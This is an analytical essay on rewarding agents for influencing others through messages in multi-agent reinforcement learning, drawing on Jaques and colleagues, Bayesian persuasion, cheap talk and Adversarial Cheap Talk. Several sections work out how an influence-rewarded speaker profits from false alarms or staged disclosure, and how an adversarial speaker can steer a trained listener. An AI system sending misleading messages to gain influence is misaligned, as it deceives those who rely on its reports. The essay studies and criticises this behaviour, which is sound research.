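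The second weighting appears in the algorithm in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. Lowe and colleagues used the calculation to measure whether listeners responded to messages, not to reward speakers. For each new game, their algorithm takes the probability of each message from the speaker's policy given its own observation and normalises the probabilities within that game. They did this because, if a game's payoffs affect both the message and the response, a measure that pools all games can count that common cause as influence, or miss influence that takes a different direction in different games. But a measure of this kind gives a low value to a speaker with a reliable code, because that speaker's message hardly varies within a single game.

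The notation in Jaques and colleagues' paper allows both readings. Its main formula weights each message by its probability given the listener's situation, p(m | sʲ), where j denotes the listener. This suggests the long-run frequencies in the alarm example, because the listener does not see the predator. A later section also conditions on the listener's internal memory, which would not change the result here. However, the proof that average influence equals mutual information conditions on "all relevant" background variables without specifying whether they include the speaker's observation. If they do, the weights are the message probabilities under the speaker's own policy.

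The instructions for the public code do not settle the question. In GitHub user timf34's copy, titled *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, they include commands for training a baseline and a version in which agents predict one another's actions, but none for a version with a message channel.

The formula printed in a paper may differ from what the program computed. Lowe and colleagues' printed algorithm gives zero when a message has no effect, but the minimum values they report for this case are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols available in their three games, so the published figures seem to include an offset that the printed algorithm lacks. The offset hardly affects their conclusion, which depends on how close the measured values are to the minimum. The choice of weights matters more for an influence reward, because it determines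 whether a truthful speaker receives 0.286 bits or none.

### Whether it pays to hold back improvements

The commenter feared in 2019 that a speaker would disclose information gradually. Under long-run weights, whether the speaker gains from doing this depends on what it says along the way.

Suppose that one of eight equally likely options is correct, and the listener chooses at random among those it has not ruled out. If the speaker names the correct option at once, the probability that the listener chooses it rises from 1/8 to 1, and the speaker's reward is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The speaker could instead announce which four options contain the correct one, then which two, and finally which one. Each announcement doubles the listener's probability of choosing each remaining option, so it earns the speaker log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The total is again 3 bits, so the speaker gains nothing by delaying the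 answer.

Narrowing the choice down over three steps barely reduces the speaker's reward, though. Jaques and colleagues' agents valued a reward one step later at 99% of an immediate one, which would reduce the total from 3 bits to 2.97. The listener loses much more. If the correct option is worth 1 point per step, the listener earns 3 points over three steps when the speaker names it at once, but on average only 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75 points when the speaker narrows the choice down. The influence reward therefore gives the speaker only a very weak reason to name the option at once.

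If the reward counted changes of action, a speaker could earn more by delaying the answer. Suppose the listener stays with its current option until a message rules that option out. Naming the correct option immediately makes the listener move with probability 7/8, so the speaker earns 0.875 changes on average. Halving the set of options three times gives a 1/2 chance of a move each time, or 1.5 changes on average. In the earlier example of options A to Z, naming each improvement in turn would earn 25 changes instead of one.

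The commenter's own example differs from halving, because there the speaker recommends particular options that it knows are not the best. This can pay even under the KL reward. Suppose the eight options are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 points per step, in an order that only the speaker knows and that changes each time. If the speaker first names the fourth-best option, then the third-best, the second-best and the best, it earns

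log₂ 8 + log₂ 7 + log₂ 6 + log₂ 5 = 10.7 bits

The speaker would earn 3 bits by naming the best option at once. The listener has good reason to follow each recommendation, since the recommended option beats the average of those it has not yet heard about. Over four steps the listener earns 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 26 points, compared with 18 from choosing at random and 32 from hearing the best option immediately. The 3-bit limit applies to information about which option is best. A speaker that also leads the listener through intermediate choices transmits information about the ranking, and the reward counts that information too.

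The worry about rationing is therefore justified under the KL reward for some kinds of partial disclosure. If the average uses the speaker's own probabilities, all these schemes get zero reward, because the speaker assigns probability 1 to the message it sends.

Economists have found a similar incentive for sellers of information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) mentions work by Johannes Hörner and Andrzej Skrzypacz showing that a seller can earn more in total by releasing partly informative signals one after another.

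### Persuasion by a speaker that can commit

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example closely resembles the alarm that sounds half the time. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation in advance and must report its full outcome honestly.

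Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfectly accurate investigation leads her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Half the defendants it points to are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

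The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she always acquitted, she would be right 70% of the time. With the investigation, she is right in all of the 40% of cases where she acquits and half of the 60% where she convicts, which is again 70%. The listener in the alarm example is in the same position. After silence it knows that there is no predator, and after an alarm fleeing and staying are equally good. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, under the sender's best signal, the receiver is certain she is right when she takes the action the sender likes least, and is indifferent between two actions whenever she is uncertain.

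The prosecutor, however, wants as many convictions as possible, while a speaker rewarded for influence wants the listener's actions to be divided as evenly as possible. If the prosecutor were rewarded for influence instead, he would stop at a conviction rate of 50%, and the judge would be right 80% of the time. The two aims lead to the same alarm rate in the predator example only because the highest rate the listener will tolerate happens to be exactly 50%.

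The model also assumes that the sender can commit. The prosecutor fixes the rule that connects the facts to the report before he knows the facts, and he cannot alter or conceal the result. Kamenica (2019) notes in a review that senders have less commitment power in models of cheap talk, verifiable messages or costly signals. Commitment matters because the prosecutor would prefer to report guilt even when the investigation pointed to innocence, and a judge who knew he could do so would ignore his report.

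Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show that the sender's equilibrium payoff in this kind of model is typically the same however the receiver chooses when she is indifferent, so the payoff is robust to slightly imperfect commitment. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, remove commitment altogether. Their sender privately gathers information and chooses what to disclose, and the receiver does not know how many experiments the sender could run. Under general conditions, the sender can still do as well as with full commitment. But this requires the sender to disclose its findings verifiably, and a listener who receives only bare symbols cannot check them.

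### Persuasion by a speaker that cannot commit

In cheap talk, the speaker chooses its message after seeing the facts and isn't bound to a code. This probably describes a learning agent better than Kamenica and Gentzkow's model does, because no one enforces a code on the agent.

The speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model cannot commit either, but its preferences depend on the truth. It wants the listener's action to be higher or lower than the listener would choose, usually by a limited amount, so the two share some interests, which make the speaker's reports of a range credible. Before the speaker learns the facts, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges, at least under Crawford and Sobel's additional assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that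 such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

An influence reward alone gives the speaker no such interest in the truth. Its position is closer to that of the sender in Lipnowski and Ravid's (2020) *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, whose preferences do not depend on the facts. That sender would always choose the message that brought it the best response, so in equilibrium all the messages it sends must be equally good for it. The paper's main observation is that the sender gains credibility by degrading information that serves its own interests.

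A speaker that earns 1 point each time the listener flees illustrates the effect of losing commitment. Its payoff is 0 when the listener estimates the risk at below 10%, and 1 when the estimate is 10% or higher. With commitment, the speaker's best average payoff is the height, at the starting risk of 5%, of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph of payoff against estimated risk. (A concave curve never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points.) This curve rises in a straight line from 0 at no risk to 1 at 10%, so its height at 5% is 0.5. The speaker then sends the alarm on half of all occasions.

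When the speaker cannot commit to a rule for sending messages, Lipnowski and Ravid use the quasiconcave envelope instead. This is the lowest curve on or above the plot that never dips between two higher points. The plot already never dips this way, so the envelope is the plot itself, and its height at 5% is 0. Cheap talk therefore gains this speaker nothing. As long as the listener responded to alarms, the speaker would gain more from an alarm than from silence, so it would raise the alarm every time, and the listener would stop responding.

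The speaker that earns influence does not lose anything in the same situation. With the alarm sounding on half of all occasions, an alarm and a silence each pay 1 bit. The speaker has no reason to depart from its code on any particular occasion, and the listener is willing to flee. The code is therefore an equilibrium even though nothing binds the speaker. False alarms degrade the alarm in two ways, by making it weaker evidence of a predator and by making it less profitable to send. (The second effect takes the case outside Lipnowski and Ravid's model, because the speaker's pay depends on how common each response is and not only on what the listener believes or does.)

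This balance depends partly on the numbers chosen. Suppose the listener loses 5 points instead of 10 by staying when a predator is near. It then flees only if the risk is at least 20%, so the speaker can raise the alarm on at most 25% of occasions. At that rate the speaker's reward is 2 bits for an alarm and 0.42 for silence, so it wants to raise still more alarms. The listener could flee after only a fraction of alarms, but whatever the fraction, the speaker would still get more for an alarm than for silence. In the only remaining equilibrium, the listener ignores the messages and loses 0.25 points per occasion. Truthful alarms would have reduced this loss to 0.05.

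An influence reward can thus lead to useless messages that the listener either acts on or ignores, depending on how much the listener loses from a mistake. Influence disappears in the second case, as Jaques and colleagues' argument predicts. But the argument also suggests that the speaker would then return to useful messages to regain its influence. It may do so for a while. Once the listener starts to respond again, false alarms again increase the speaker's reward, so the agents could plausibly go through repeated cycles of trust and exaggeration.

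### What correct beliefs protect

In both equilibria the listener does no worse than it would with no channel. The theorem about free information applies because the listener's loss depends only on its own action and the predator.

The theorem assumes that the listener knows the speaker's code. Little (2023), an overview of formal models of persuasion, treats this knowledge as part of being fully rational. A learning listener has to estimate the code from past results, and the speaker may change it in the meantime.

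Suppose the listener learned to flee from alarms while they were truthful and has not yet adjusted. A speaker that raises the alarm on a random half of occasions earns 1 bit on average, the same as one that raises it for every predator. The listener loses 0.5 points from fleeing and 0.25 from unannounced predators, a total of 0.75. If the speaker raises the alarm on half of all occasions but never when a predator is present, it still earns 1 bit, and the listener loses 1 point. The speaker has a reason to raise the alarm for real predators only because the listener may stop responding. Until the listener does stop, the channel can leave it worse off than having no channel.

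The calculation simplifies in other ways. It has one speaker, one listener and two actions, and it counts only the listener's next action. It also assumes that the speaker finds the code that earns the most reward, which a learning algorithm may fail to do. The choice of KL divergence seems less important. Jaques and colleagues reported that their influence reward was robust to the measure used. One alternative they tried, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, gives the truthful speaker the same incentive to send false alarms, since the reward is 0.86 bits for an alarm and 0.03 for silence.

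### A speaker with a stake in the outcome

The results so far apply to a speaker whose own environmental reward has no weight or does not depend on what the listener does. In the full formula, r = αe + βc, the environmental term, αe, can restrain exaggeration if the speaker loses reward when the listener does.

Suppose the speaker loses exactly as many points as the listener. If it raises the alarm on a share x of occasions and covers every predator, its average reward is

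r = −αx + βH(x)

One more false alarm costs the speaker α and gains it β × log₂((1 − x)/x) in influence. The two balance when

x = 1 / (1 + 2^(α/β))

The rate in this formula falls to 5%, the truthful rate, when α is 4.25 times β. A speaker that shares all the listener's losses therefore stays truthful only if a lost point counts at least 4.25 times as much as one bit of influence. At lower ratios it exaggerates, but it still announces every predator because it would lose 10 points for each one it didn't announce.

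In Harvest, one of the two games in Jaques and colleagues' experiments, the best setting they found was α = 1 and β = 4.825. With those weights, the speaker in the alarm example would raise the alarm 46% of the time, and 89% of its alarms would be false. In Cleanup, the other game, α was 0 and β was 2.752, with which the speaker would raise the alarm the full 50% of the time. The example shows that a shared interest can have very little effect when the weight on influence is several times larger, but its rates are not predictions for the games, where rewards come from apples and the amounts of influence differ.

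The speaker's interests may also conflict with the listener's. If the speaker can eat any food the listener leaves behind when fleeing, an alarm earns the speaker food as well as influence. The speaker would then want to raise the alarm more than half the time. The listener would have to respond to fewer alarms, or ignore them all, to avoid doing worse than it would with no channel.

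## The first experiment that rewarded influential messages, and what its measures show

In theory, an influence reward can lead a speaker to send many false messages to a listener that keeps responding. Jaques and colleagues ran the first experiment that rewarded learning agents for influential messages, and their agents collected more apples as a group than agents without the reward. The researchers did not check whether the messages were true or measure how much a listener gained from them. They used the group's results and several indirect statistics to argue that the messages were useful.

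### Two games about shared apples

The experiment used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which each agent can gain by acting selfishly but everyone does better if everyone cooperates. Five agents move around a grid. Each sees only part of it and earns 1 point for every apple it collects. An agent can also fire a beam, in which case it loses 1 point and any agent hit by the beam loses 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow only after agents have cleaned a river. An agent cannot harvest while it is cleaning, so each one earns more if others do the cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch harvested too quickly does not recover. The group collects more in the long run if everyone holds back, but when one agent leaves an apple, another may take it.

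Agents could choose from nine symbols in the best setting for Cleanup and seven in the best setting for Harvest. A single neural network with a memory took in the agent's view and the incoming symbols, and output both the policy for moves and the policy for symbols. The symbol policy received environmental reward in the best setting for Harvest but not in the best setting for Cleanup.

Jaques and colleagues compared these agents with two others. The first used A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and had no channel. The second, the ablated control, had the same network and channel, but its symbol policy learned only from environmental reward. This control matters because, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* points out, the extra capacity that comes with a channel may help agents learn even if they never communicate. The researchers searched at random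 for good hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). They then trained each type of agent five times with its best settings, using a different random seed each time.

### The collective rewards

Agents with the influence reward learned faster than the control and had a significantly higher collective reward for most of training in both games. The table gives the collective reward over the last 50 steps for several methods.

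| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through moves | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through moves, estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Inequity aversion, an earlier method by Hughes and colleagues, penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from the group's, so the agents must be able to see one another's rewards. In the last row, each agent learned to predict the others' moves and used those predictions to calculate its own influence.

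Agents rewarded for influential messages scored nearly twice the baseline's total in both Harvest and Cleanup. They scored higher than agents trained with inequity aversion in Harvest but lower in Cleanup, and lower than agents rewarded for influential moves in both games. Jaques and colleagues give only a learning curve for the ablated control, not a final total.

These totals are some evidence that listeners benefited. All five agents both sent and received messages, so the average listener earned about 33 points in Cleanup and 190 in Harvest, compared with 18 and 97 in the baseline. But these agents differed from the baseline in having a channel, a larger network and an extra reward, so the gain may not have come from the information in the messages.

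An average can also be high when some agents gained nothing. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to value the rest of the group's reward as well as their own, every Cleanup solution with a total above 20 left at least one agent without a positive reward. They therefore also multiplied each total by an index of equality, and the influence agents still did best. The influence agents also kept their advantage when the researchers averaged over the five best hyperparameter settings instead of only the best one.

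Jaques and colleagues took the Cleanup setting as a sign that influence alone can train an effective communication policy. Another explanation is that the speaker's own apples are a poor guide to which symbol it should send. A symbol affects the speaker's harvest only through other agents' actions, often many steps later, and many other events affect that harvest in the meantime. Removing this noisy reward could improve training even if the influence reward taught the speaker little about what listeners needed.

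### Did the agents learn to cooperate, or did the game change?

The respondent in the 2019 newsletter discussion objected that an added reward can change the game without teaching cooperation. The respondent also made a testable prediction that the method would not produce cooperation in games where the problem isn't overuse of a shared resource.

Some of the training runs in Harvest support this objection. In these runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group's total was very high because only four agents were exploiting the trees. Jaques and colleagues reasonably excluded these runs, as Hughes and colleagues had done before them, but the runs show that the total can rise because an agent has failed. An agent that collected some apples, but far fewer than it could, would raise the total in the same way, and the exclusion would not remove that run.

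The objection applies more strongly to influential moves than to influential messages. An agent may have to give up an apple to make a move that influences others. Sending a symbol takes no time away from harvesting, because the agent chooses a symbol and a move at the same step, and the output that chooses moves gets no reward for influence.

The influence reward could still affect moves indirectly, because the outputs that choose moves and symbols share most of a network. Unless the program prevents it, training the symbol output adjusts the shared layers, which also determine the moves. Jaques and colleagues do not mention preventing this. Their argument that listeners act only on helpful messages assumes that environmental reward alone trains the listener's moves. That may be true of the output that chooses moves but not of the shared layers.

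They also suggested that influence could stabilise learning, because each agent's training updates vary less from one sample to the next when agents' actions depend on one another. They proposed this for influential moves, but if it also holds for messages, the group could learn faster even if the messages contained no accurate information about apples.

A further control could test the respondent's suggestion that other extra rewards might have worked as well. It would reward the symbol policy by a similar amount for something unrelated to listeners, such as using all the symbols equally often, and check whether the group's total rose as much.

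Jaques and colleagues also built a small game in which the influence reward led a selfish agent to help. One agent is trapped in a box, and another can either open the box or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. After training, an ordinary agent opened the box in none of the test runs, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88%. But the agent outside had no way to gain comparable influence by harming the trapped one, so the game could not show whether it would have chosen to help or harm if both had been options.

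### The evidence that listeners benefited

The clearest case of an accurate signal comes from the experiment with moves. In one Cleanup run, an agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple. Another agent could therefore infer from its movement that there was an apple outside its own view, and an agent cleaning the river could infer from its staying still that no apples had grown yet. Viewers can confirm that the signal was truthful by comparing it with the map in the recording. Jaques and colleagues saw a similar effect in Harvest.

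This does not answer the question for messages. An agent that walked towards an imaginary apple would waste time it could have spent on a real one, but it would lose nothing by sending a false symbol.

Jaques and colleagues analysed the symbols with a statistic called speaker consistency, which runs from 0 to 1. It is high if an agent always sends the same symbol when it makes a particular move and makes that move whenever it sends the symbol. Agents with the influence reward scored higher than the control. A consistent speaker is truthful only about its own behaviour, but this can be useful. In Cleanup, an agent might want to know whether another agent is already cleaning. Speaker consistency doesn't measure whether symbols match facts about the world, so a speaker that sends the same symbol whenever it walks north gets a high score whether or not there are apples there.

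A second statistic, instantaneous coordination, is the mutual information between a speaker's symbol and a listener's next move. The control agents showed almost none. Agents with the influence reward showed a lot, but only when the researchers restricted the analysis to steps where influence was at or above its mean. This restriction makes the result less impressive, because influence is high when the listener's response to the symbol differs from its usual behaviour, so selecting those steps favours the ones where symbols and moves are linked.

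Influence exceeded its mean in fewer than 10% of timesteps. Jaques and colleagues concluded that listeners paid attention only when it was beneficial. The figure is consistent with that explanation, but also with a speaker that exaggerates. In the earlier alarm example, a speaker that raises the alarm on 9% of occasions has above-average influence only on those occasions, and 44% of its alarms are false. Rare influence shows that the listener usually does the same thing whatever it hears, but not that it is right to respond the rest of the time.

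### The correlation between influence and reward

The most direct evidence that the messages were useful is the correlation mentioned earlier between how much messages influenced each agent and how much environmental reward it earned. Across 100 sampled combinations of hyperparameters and random seeds, Jaques and colleagues found a correlation of .67 in Cleanup and .34 in Harvest, and either would very rarely occur by chance.

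However, training can go well or badly for many reasons, and a good run could raise both the influence agents receive and the number of apples they collect. For example, two agents in a failed run might receive 0 and 0.02 bits of influence and collect 2 apples and 1 apple. Two agents in a successful run might receive 0.20 and 0.22 bits and collect 20 and 19 apples. Within each run, the agent that responds more to messages collects fewer apples, but the correlation across all four agents is 0.99 because both numbers are much higher in the successful run.

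Jaques and colleagues normalised the figures before correlating them. This could have removed the problem if they compared each agent only with others in the same run, but they do not say whether they did. Even then, an agent that had learned to interpret its surroundings well might both collect more apples and respond more strongly to messages, without its responses helping it collect apples. The weaker correlation in Harvest also leaves most of the variation in reward unexplained.

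Such a correlation also cannot show how the agents would have done without a channel. If all five had come to rely on messages and stopped exploring for themselves, the ones that followed the messages most closely might have done best, even though all five would have done better by learning to find apples on their own.

The same agents trained together, so the groups in the experiment met Jaques and colleagues' condition that agents interact repeatedly. The reported results do not include a test of a trained speaker with a new listener, who would have had no chance to learn when that speaker was reliable.

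### Messages that predict actions but change nothing

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, from the same period, includes an experiment that shows how misleading speaker consistency can be. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on matrix games, in which each agent picks one of 2, 4 or 8 actions, depending on the game. Each agent has a table that gives its reward for every combination of actions, and the agents' interests only partly overlap. Both agents see both tables, send each other one symbol, and then act at the same time.

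When the reward tables stayed the same in every round, the agents adapted to each other and did not learn to communicate. Lowe and colleagues then drew new tables at random for each round to make an opponent's action harder to predict, and the agents seemed to communicate. The mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own next action was far higher than for random symbols, and one agent clearly signalled what it was about to do.

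To test whether these signals mattered, the researchers trained other pairs of agents with a scrambled channel, which replaced every symbol with a random one before it arrived. In further versions, they left the symbol output untrained or gave each agent separate networks for actions and symbols.

| Measure and version | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency, normal channel | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
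| Speaker consistency, scrambled channel | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Speaker consistency, untrained symbols | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Speaker consistency, separate networks | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Reward, normal channel | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.12 |
| Reward, scrambled channel | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.13 |

When the channel was scrambled, listeners could learn nothing from the symbols, but the speakers' symbols still matched their actions about as well as before, and the agents' rewards hardly changed. This is positive signalling without positive listening, and a result based only on speaker consistency cannot rule it out.

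Lowe and colleagues traced the effect to the shared network. To choose an action, the network has to sort situations by which action suits them, and the layer that does this sorting also feeds the symbol output. Even an untrained symbol output therefore tends to produce different symbols for different actions. The effect nearly disappeared when actions and symbols came from separate networks. Giving the agents a memory of the previous five rounds did not change the general pattern.

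Each agent's symbol was truthful about its next action but useless to the listener, which could already see the speaker's reward table. When Lowe and colleagues trained an additional network to predict an agent's action, removing that agent's symbol from the input did not significantly reduce the network's accuracy.

Jaques and colleagues' agents also had a shared network, which may explain some of their speaker consistency too. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the control agents had the same design and scored lower. But agents that have learned to play well may distinguish more sharply between situations that call for different actions, and this could raise their consistency even if their communication hasn't improved.

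### Measuring whether the listener responds

The measure of listening discussed earlier, Lowe and colleagues' causal influence of communication, substitutes each possible symbol in turn within a single game. In their experiment, its value was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of games with two actions, 97.9% with four and 99.9% with eight. Changing the message therefore had almost no effect on the listener in nearly all games.

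Substitution can detect listening that instantaneous coordination misses, because instantaneous coordination only counts how often symbols and actions occur together. Suppose a speaker always announces its next action truthfully, and the listener always chooses the best reply. If the reward tables change at random, the best reply to the speaker's first action is sometimes the listener's first action and sometimes its second. Averaged over many rounds, the symbol and the reply look unrelated, so instantaneous coordination is zero even though the listener uses every message. Jaques and colleagues' control agents had near-zero coordination, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they were not listening.

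The causal influence of communication measures only listening. It includes neither the facts a message might describe nor the reward the listener earns by responding. The influence reward rewards speakers for nearly the same quantity, so a high value among agents trained with it shows that the training achieved its target but isn't independent evidence that communication is going well. Lowe and colleagues warned that agents might exploit such measures and advised researchers to use several.

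*Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), for example, combined measures. It reported a causal influence of 1.0 as a sign that the listener was very sensitive to messages. It also reported that the listener's connections to the channel grew stronger as its reward rose above that of an agent without communication, which succeeded half the time. The second finding is better evidence of whether the messages were useful, because it links listening to results.

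*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening differently, by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives. Without substitution, though, the classifier may predict accurately even if the agent ignores the messages. For example, if a speaker and a listener see the same prey, the speaker's symbol may predict that the listener will chase it.

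### The missing test

The simplest test of whether a listener benefits is to interfere with the messages it receives and measure the change in its own environmental reward. The published results for Cleanup and Harvest do not include this test.

Replacing all messages with zeros after training gives the network an input it may never have seen. Lowe and colleagues point out that the network may then fail even if the messages were useless. Shuffling the messages avoids most of this problem. The listener receives a symbol that the speaker sent at another time, so each symbol is as common as before but is no longer connected to the current situation.

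But shuffling after training can exaggerate the benefit of a channel, because the listener may have come to depend on it. The table illustrates this with the alarm example. It gives the listener's average loss per occasion if it flees after every alarm and stays after every silence, and its average loss if it never had a channel. The figures are original calculations.

| Speaker | Messages intact | Messages shuffled | Never had a channel |
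|---|---|---|---|
| Raises only true alarms | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| Raises alarms on half of all occasions | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The second speaker's messages don't help the listener, which would have done just as well without a channel. Shuffling them still lowers the listener's score by 0.25 points, because this listener treats silence as a sign of safety and shuffling makes silence unreliable. That drop could be mistaken for proof that the messages help.

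A complete test therefore also needs agents that train from the start without useful messages. Lowe and colleagues recommend training each algorithm with and without communication. Their scrambled channel is a good way to train without communication because it doesn't change the size of the network.

In a group of five, the experimenter can shuffle the messages that one agent receives, to test whether that agent benefits from listening while the other four carry on as usual, or shuffle everyone's, to test whether the group benefits. The two tests could give opposite results in Harvest, because a report of distant apples might help whoever reaches them first but lead the group to exhaust the patch.

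Eccles and colleagues used a related comparison in a task where two agents each see a handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and both agents earn 1 point if the listener names the sum of the digits. At intervals during training, the researchers calculated what the best possible listener would earn given how the speaker currently chose symbols. They then subtracted what the best listener would earn without a channel, when it could only guess the other digit and would be right about one time in ten. The difference measures how much useful information the messages contain. If the actual listener earns much less than the best possible one, the shortfall comes from how it uses the messages, not from what the speaker sends.

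Truthfulness needs a separate check. An experimenter could choose a fact that matters to the listener, such as whether there are apples just outside its view, and use the speaker's past behavior to estimate how likely each possibility is after each symbol. The messages are truthful if, on average, they raise the probability of the true one.

### Replications and later experiments

There does not seem to be a well-known independent rerun of the message experiment in Cleanup and Harvest.

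Eccles and colleagues tried an influence reward for the speaker in their digit task, and none of the runs reached a good result (the upper limit of the confidence interval for the success rate was 7%). With a bonus that encouraged the listener to respond to messages, 88% of runs succeeded, and with one that encouraged the speaker to send different symbols in different situations, 98% did. A likely reason for the failure is that a speaker earns no influence reward while the listener ignores every symbol, so it has nothing to learn from. The result is evidence against the influence reward as a reliable way to start communication. It provides little evidence about whether an established speaker would mislead its listener, particularly since both agents in this task earn the same reward.

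*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) later rewarded influential messages in a different game, in which each of four agents has a private supply of items. An agent can consume an item for 1 point or explore. Exploring earns nothing immediately, but after 2,000 successes it raises production for all four agents. It is certain to succeed only if at least two agents explore at once, so a message announcing an intention to explore could be valuable. The policy that chose messages received no direct reward from the environment. Its influence-based reward had a weight of 2.752, the same as Jaques and colleagues used in Cleanup.

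Kölle and colleagues tried three versions of that reward. The first was essentially the original influence reward. The second multiplied the speaker's influence by the listener's reward, and the third rewarded changes in the listener's estimate of its own future reward. In all three, every agent also received a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Averaged over three random seeds, each version gave the group a higher total reward than curiosity alone, which in turn did better than ordinary training. The second version had the highest total reward and the most stable results.

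The second version takes the listener's reward into account but does not measure whether the message caused it. A speaker can get a large reward for changing the behaviour of a listener that would have done well anyway. The listener's reward in this formula also includes its curiosity bonus, so a speaker can be rewarded for sending a listener somewhere new even if it finds nothing to consume there.

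The comparison groups had no influence reward, and Kölle and colleagues do not report a group that had the channel but trained its messages in another way. They measured total and individual returns, exploration, production and how often agents acted together. They did not measure whether messages were true, or how well a listener did when the messages it received were hidden or shuffled. In the most successful version, two of the four agents did most of the exploring while the other two mainly consumed. The messages may have helped the agents divide the work, or they may have led two of them to do work that mostly benefited the others. The group's total return would look the same either way.

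## Experiments with small learning agents whose interests conflict

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest competed for apples, but the experiment did not measure whether any of them gained by misleading the others. Other researchers have built tasks in which the speaker clearly can gain by misleading the listener, and have tracked what happens as the listener learns. Most of these speakers were rewarded for their own results in the task and some for the listener's failure, but none for influence. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what a speaker rewarded for influence would send. They do test the other half of the defence, that a listener trained on its own environmental reward will stop reacting to messages that do not help it.

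### Messages that tell the listener nothing new

The defence should be strongest when the messages are irrelevant to the task. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studied a listener that already sees everything it needs. At each step, the speaker appends a few numbers to the listener's view. These numbers do not affect the environment or the listener's reward. The speaker always appends the same numbers in the same situation, so they give the listener no new information. The speaker cannot hide anything from the listener, observe its actions or change the rule for choosing numbers while a listener is training.

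A perfect reasoner would be no worse off for receiving these numbers, and Lu and colleagues proved that the same is true of some learners. Their first proposition concerns a listener that learns using a table with one row for every combination of situation and message. Suppose this listener stands at the fork and can see the apples. If the speaker always sends red when the apples are on the left, the listener uses only the row for "apples left, red". If the speaker always sent blue instead, the listener would fill in the row for "apples left, blue" from the same experiences. As long as the rows for different messages start out identical (uniform initialisation), the listener behaves the same way at every stage of training whatever the speaker does.

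According to the second proposition, a listener whose learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy in any task of the standard kind will also reach one when it has the channel, and will then earn as much as it would have without the channel. But the proposition sets no limit on how long this takes, and Lu and colleagues note that the speaker may slow the listener's learning significantly.

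Neither proposition covers ordinary neural networks. A network uses one set of weights for all situations, so adjusting them to improve its response in one situation also changes its responses in others. The appended numbers can increase this interference by making different situations look alike.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A tiny network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It should answer +1 (go left) in situation A and −1 (go right) in situation B. The inputs are (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, and all the weights start at zero. In each lesson, the network makes the smallest change to its weights that corrects its current answer. One lesson in each situation is enough to learn both answers, because the two situations use different weights.

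If a speaker appends the number 2 in both situations, the inputs become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). After its first lesson in A, the network answers +0.8 in B, where it should answer −1. Correcting that answer lowers its answer in A to −0.44, so the listener now turns the wrong way in A. Each further pair of lessons reduces the error in A by 36%, and it takes ten pairs in all to bring the answer within 3% of the right one. The weight on the appended number eventually returns to zero, so the listener learns to ignore the message, in line with the defence, but it makes many more mistakes along the way.

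A different message could help. If the speaker appended 2 in A and −2 in B, the listener's first lesson in A would move its answer in B to −0.8, most of the way to the correct answer, before any lesson in B.

### Harming, helping and steering a neural network

Lu and colleagues found both effects in larger networks. They trained listeners to balance a pole on a moving cart, control a pendulum, move a robot arm to a target and play a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The speaker appended two numbers in each of the first two tasks, four in the third and 32 in the fourth. It followed the same rule throughout each listener's training. A search program compared many slightly different speakers by their listeners' results, adjusted the rule, and started again with untrained listeners. In the pole task, the search trained more than eight million listeners.

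When the search favoured speakers whose listeners earned little reward, those listeners did far worse than listeners that received only zeros or a random network's output. Favouring speakers whose listeners earned a lot made the listeners learn faster. Lu and colleagues report these effects as learning curves, without a single score for each task, and each curve averages ten listeners paired with one trained speaker. The curves show that a speaker's rule works on listeners it was not trained with, but they don't show how reliably the search finds such a rule.

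Interference seems to explain the harm. In the pole task with a harmful speaker, the adjustments the listener made based on the early part of an attempt conflicted with those based on the end. With a helpful speaker, they reinforced each other.

In another experiment, the speaker used one rule while the listener trained and a second rule afterwards. For instance, the listener learned to move the arm to a blue circle, but after training the speaker tried to make it reach for a yellow one. The speaker succeeded almost as well as an agent trained to reach the yellow circle with full control of the arm, even though the second rule had never been trained against that listener. The messages used during the listener's training mattered, at least in the arm task. When they came from a random network, even a speaker trained specifically against that listener could not achieve full control.

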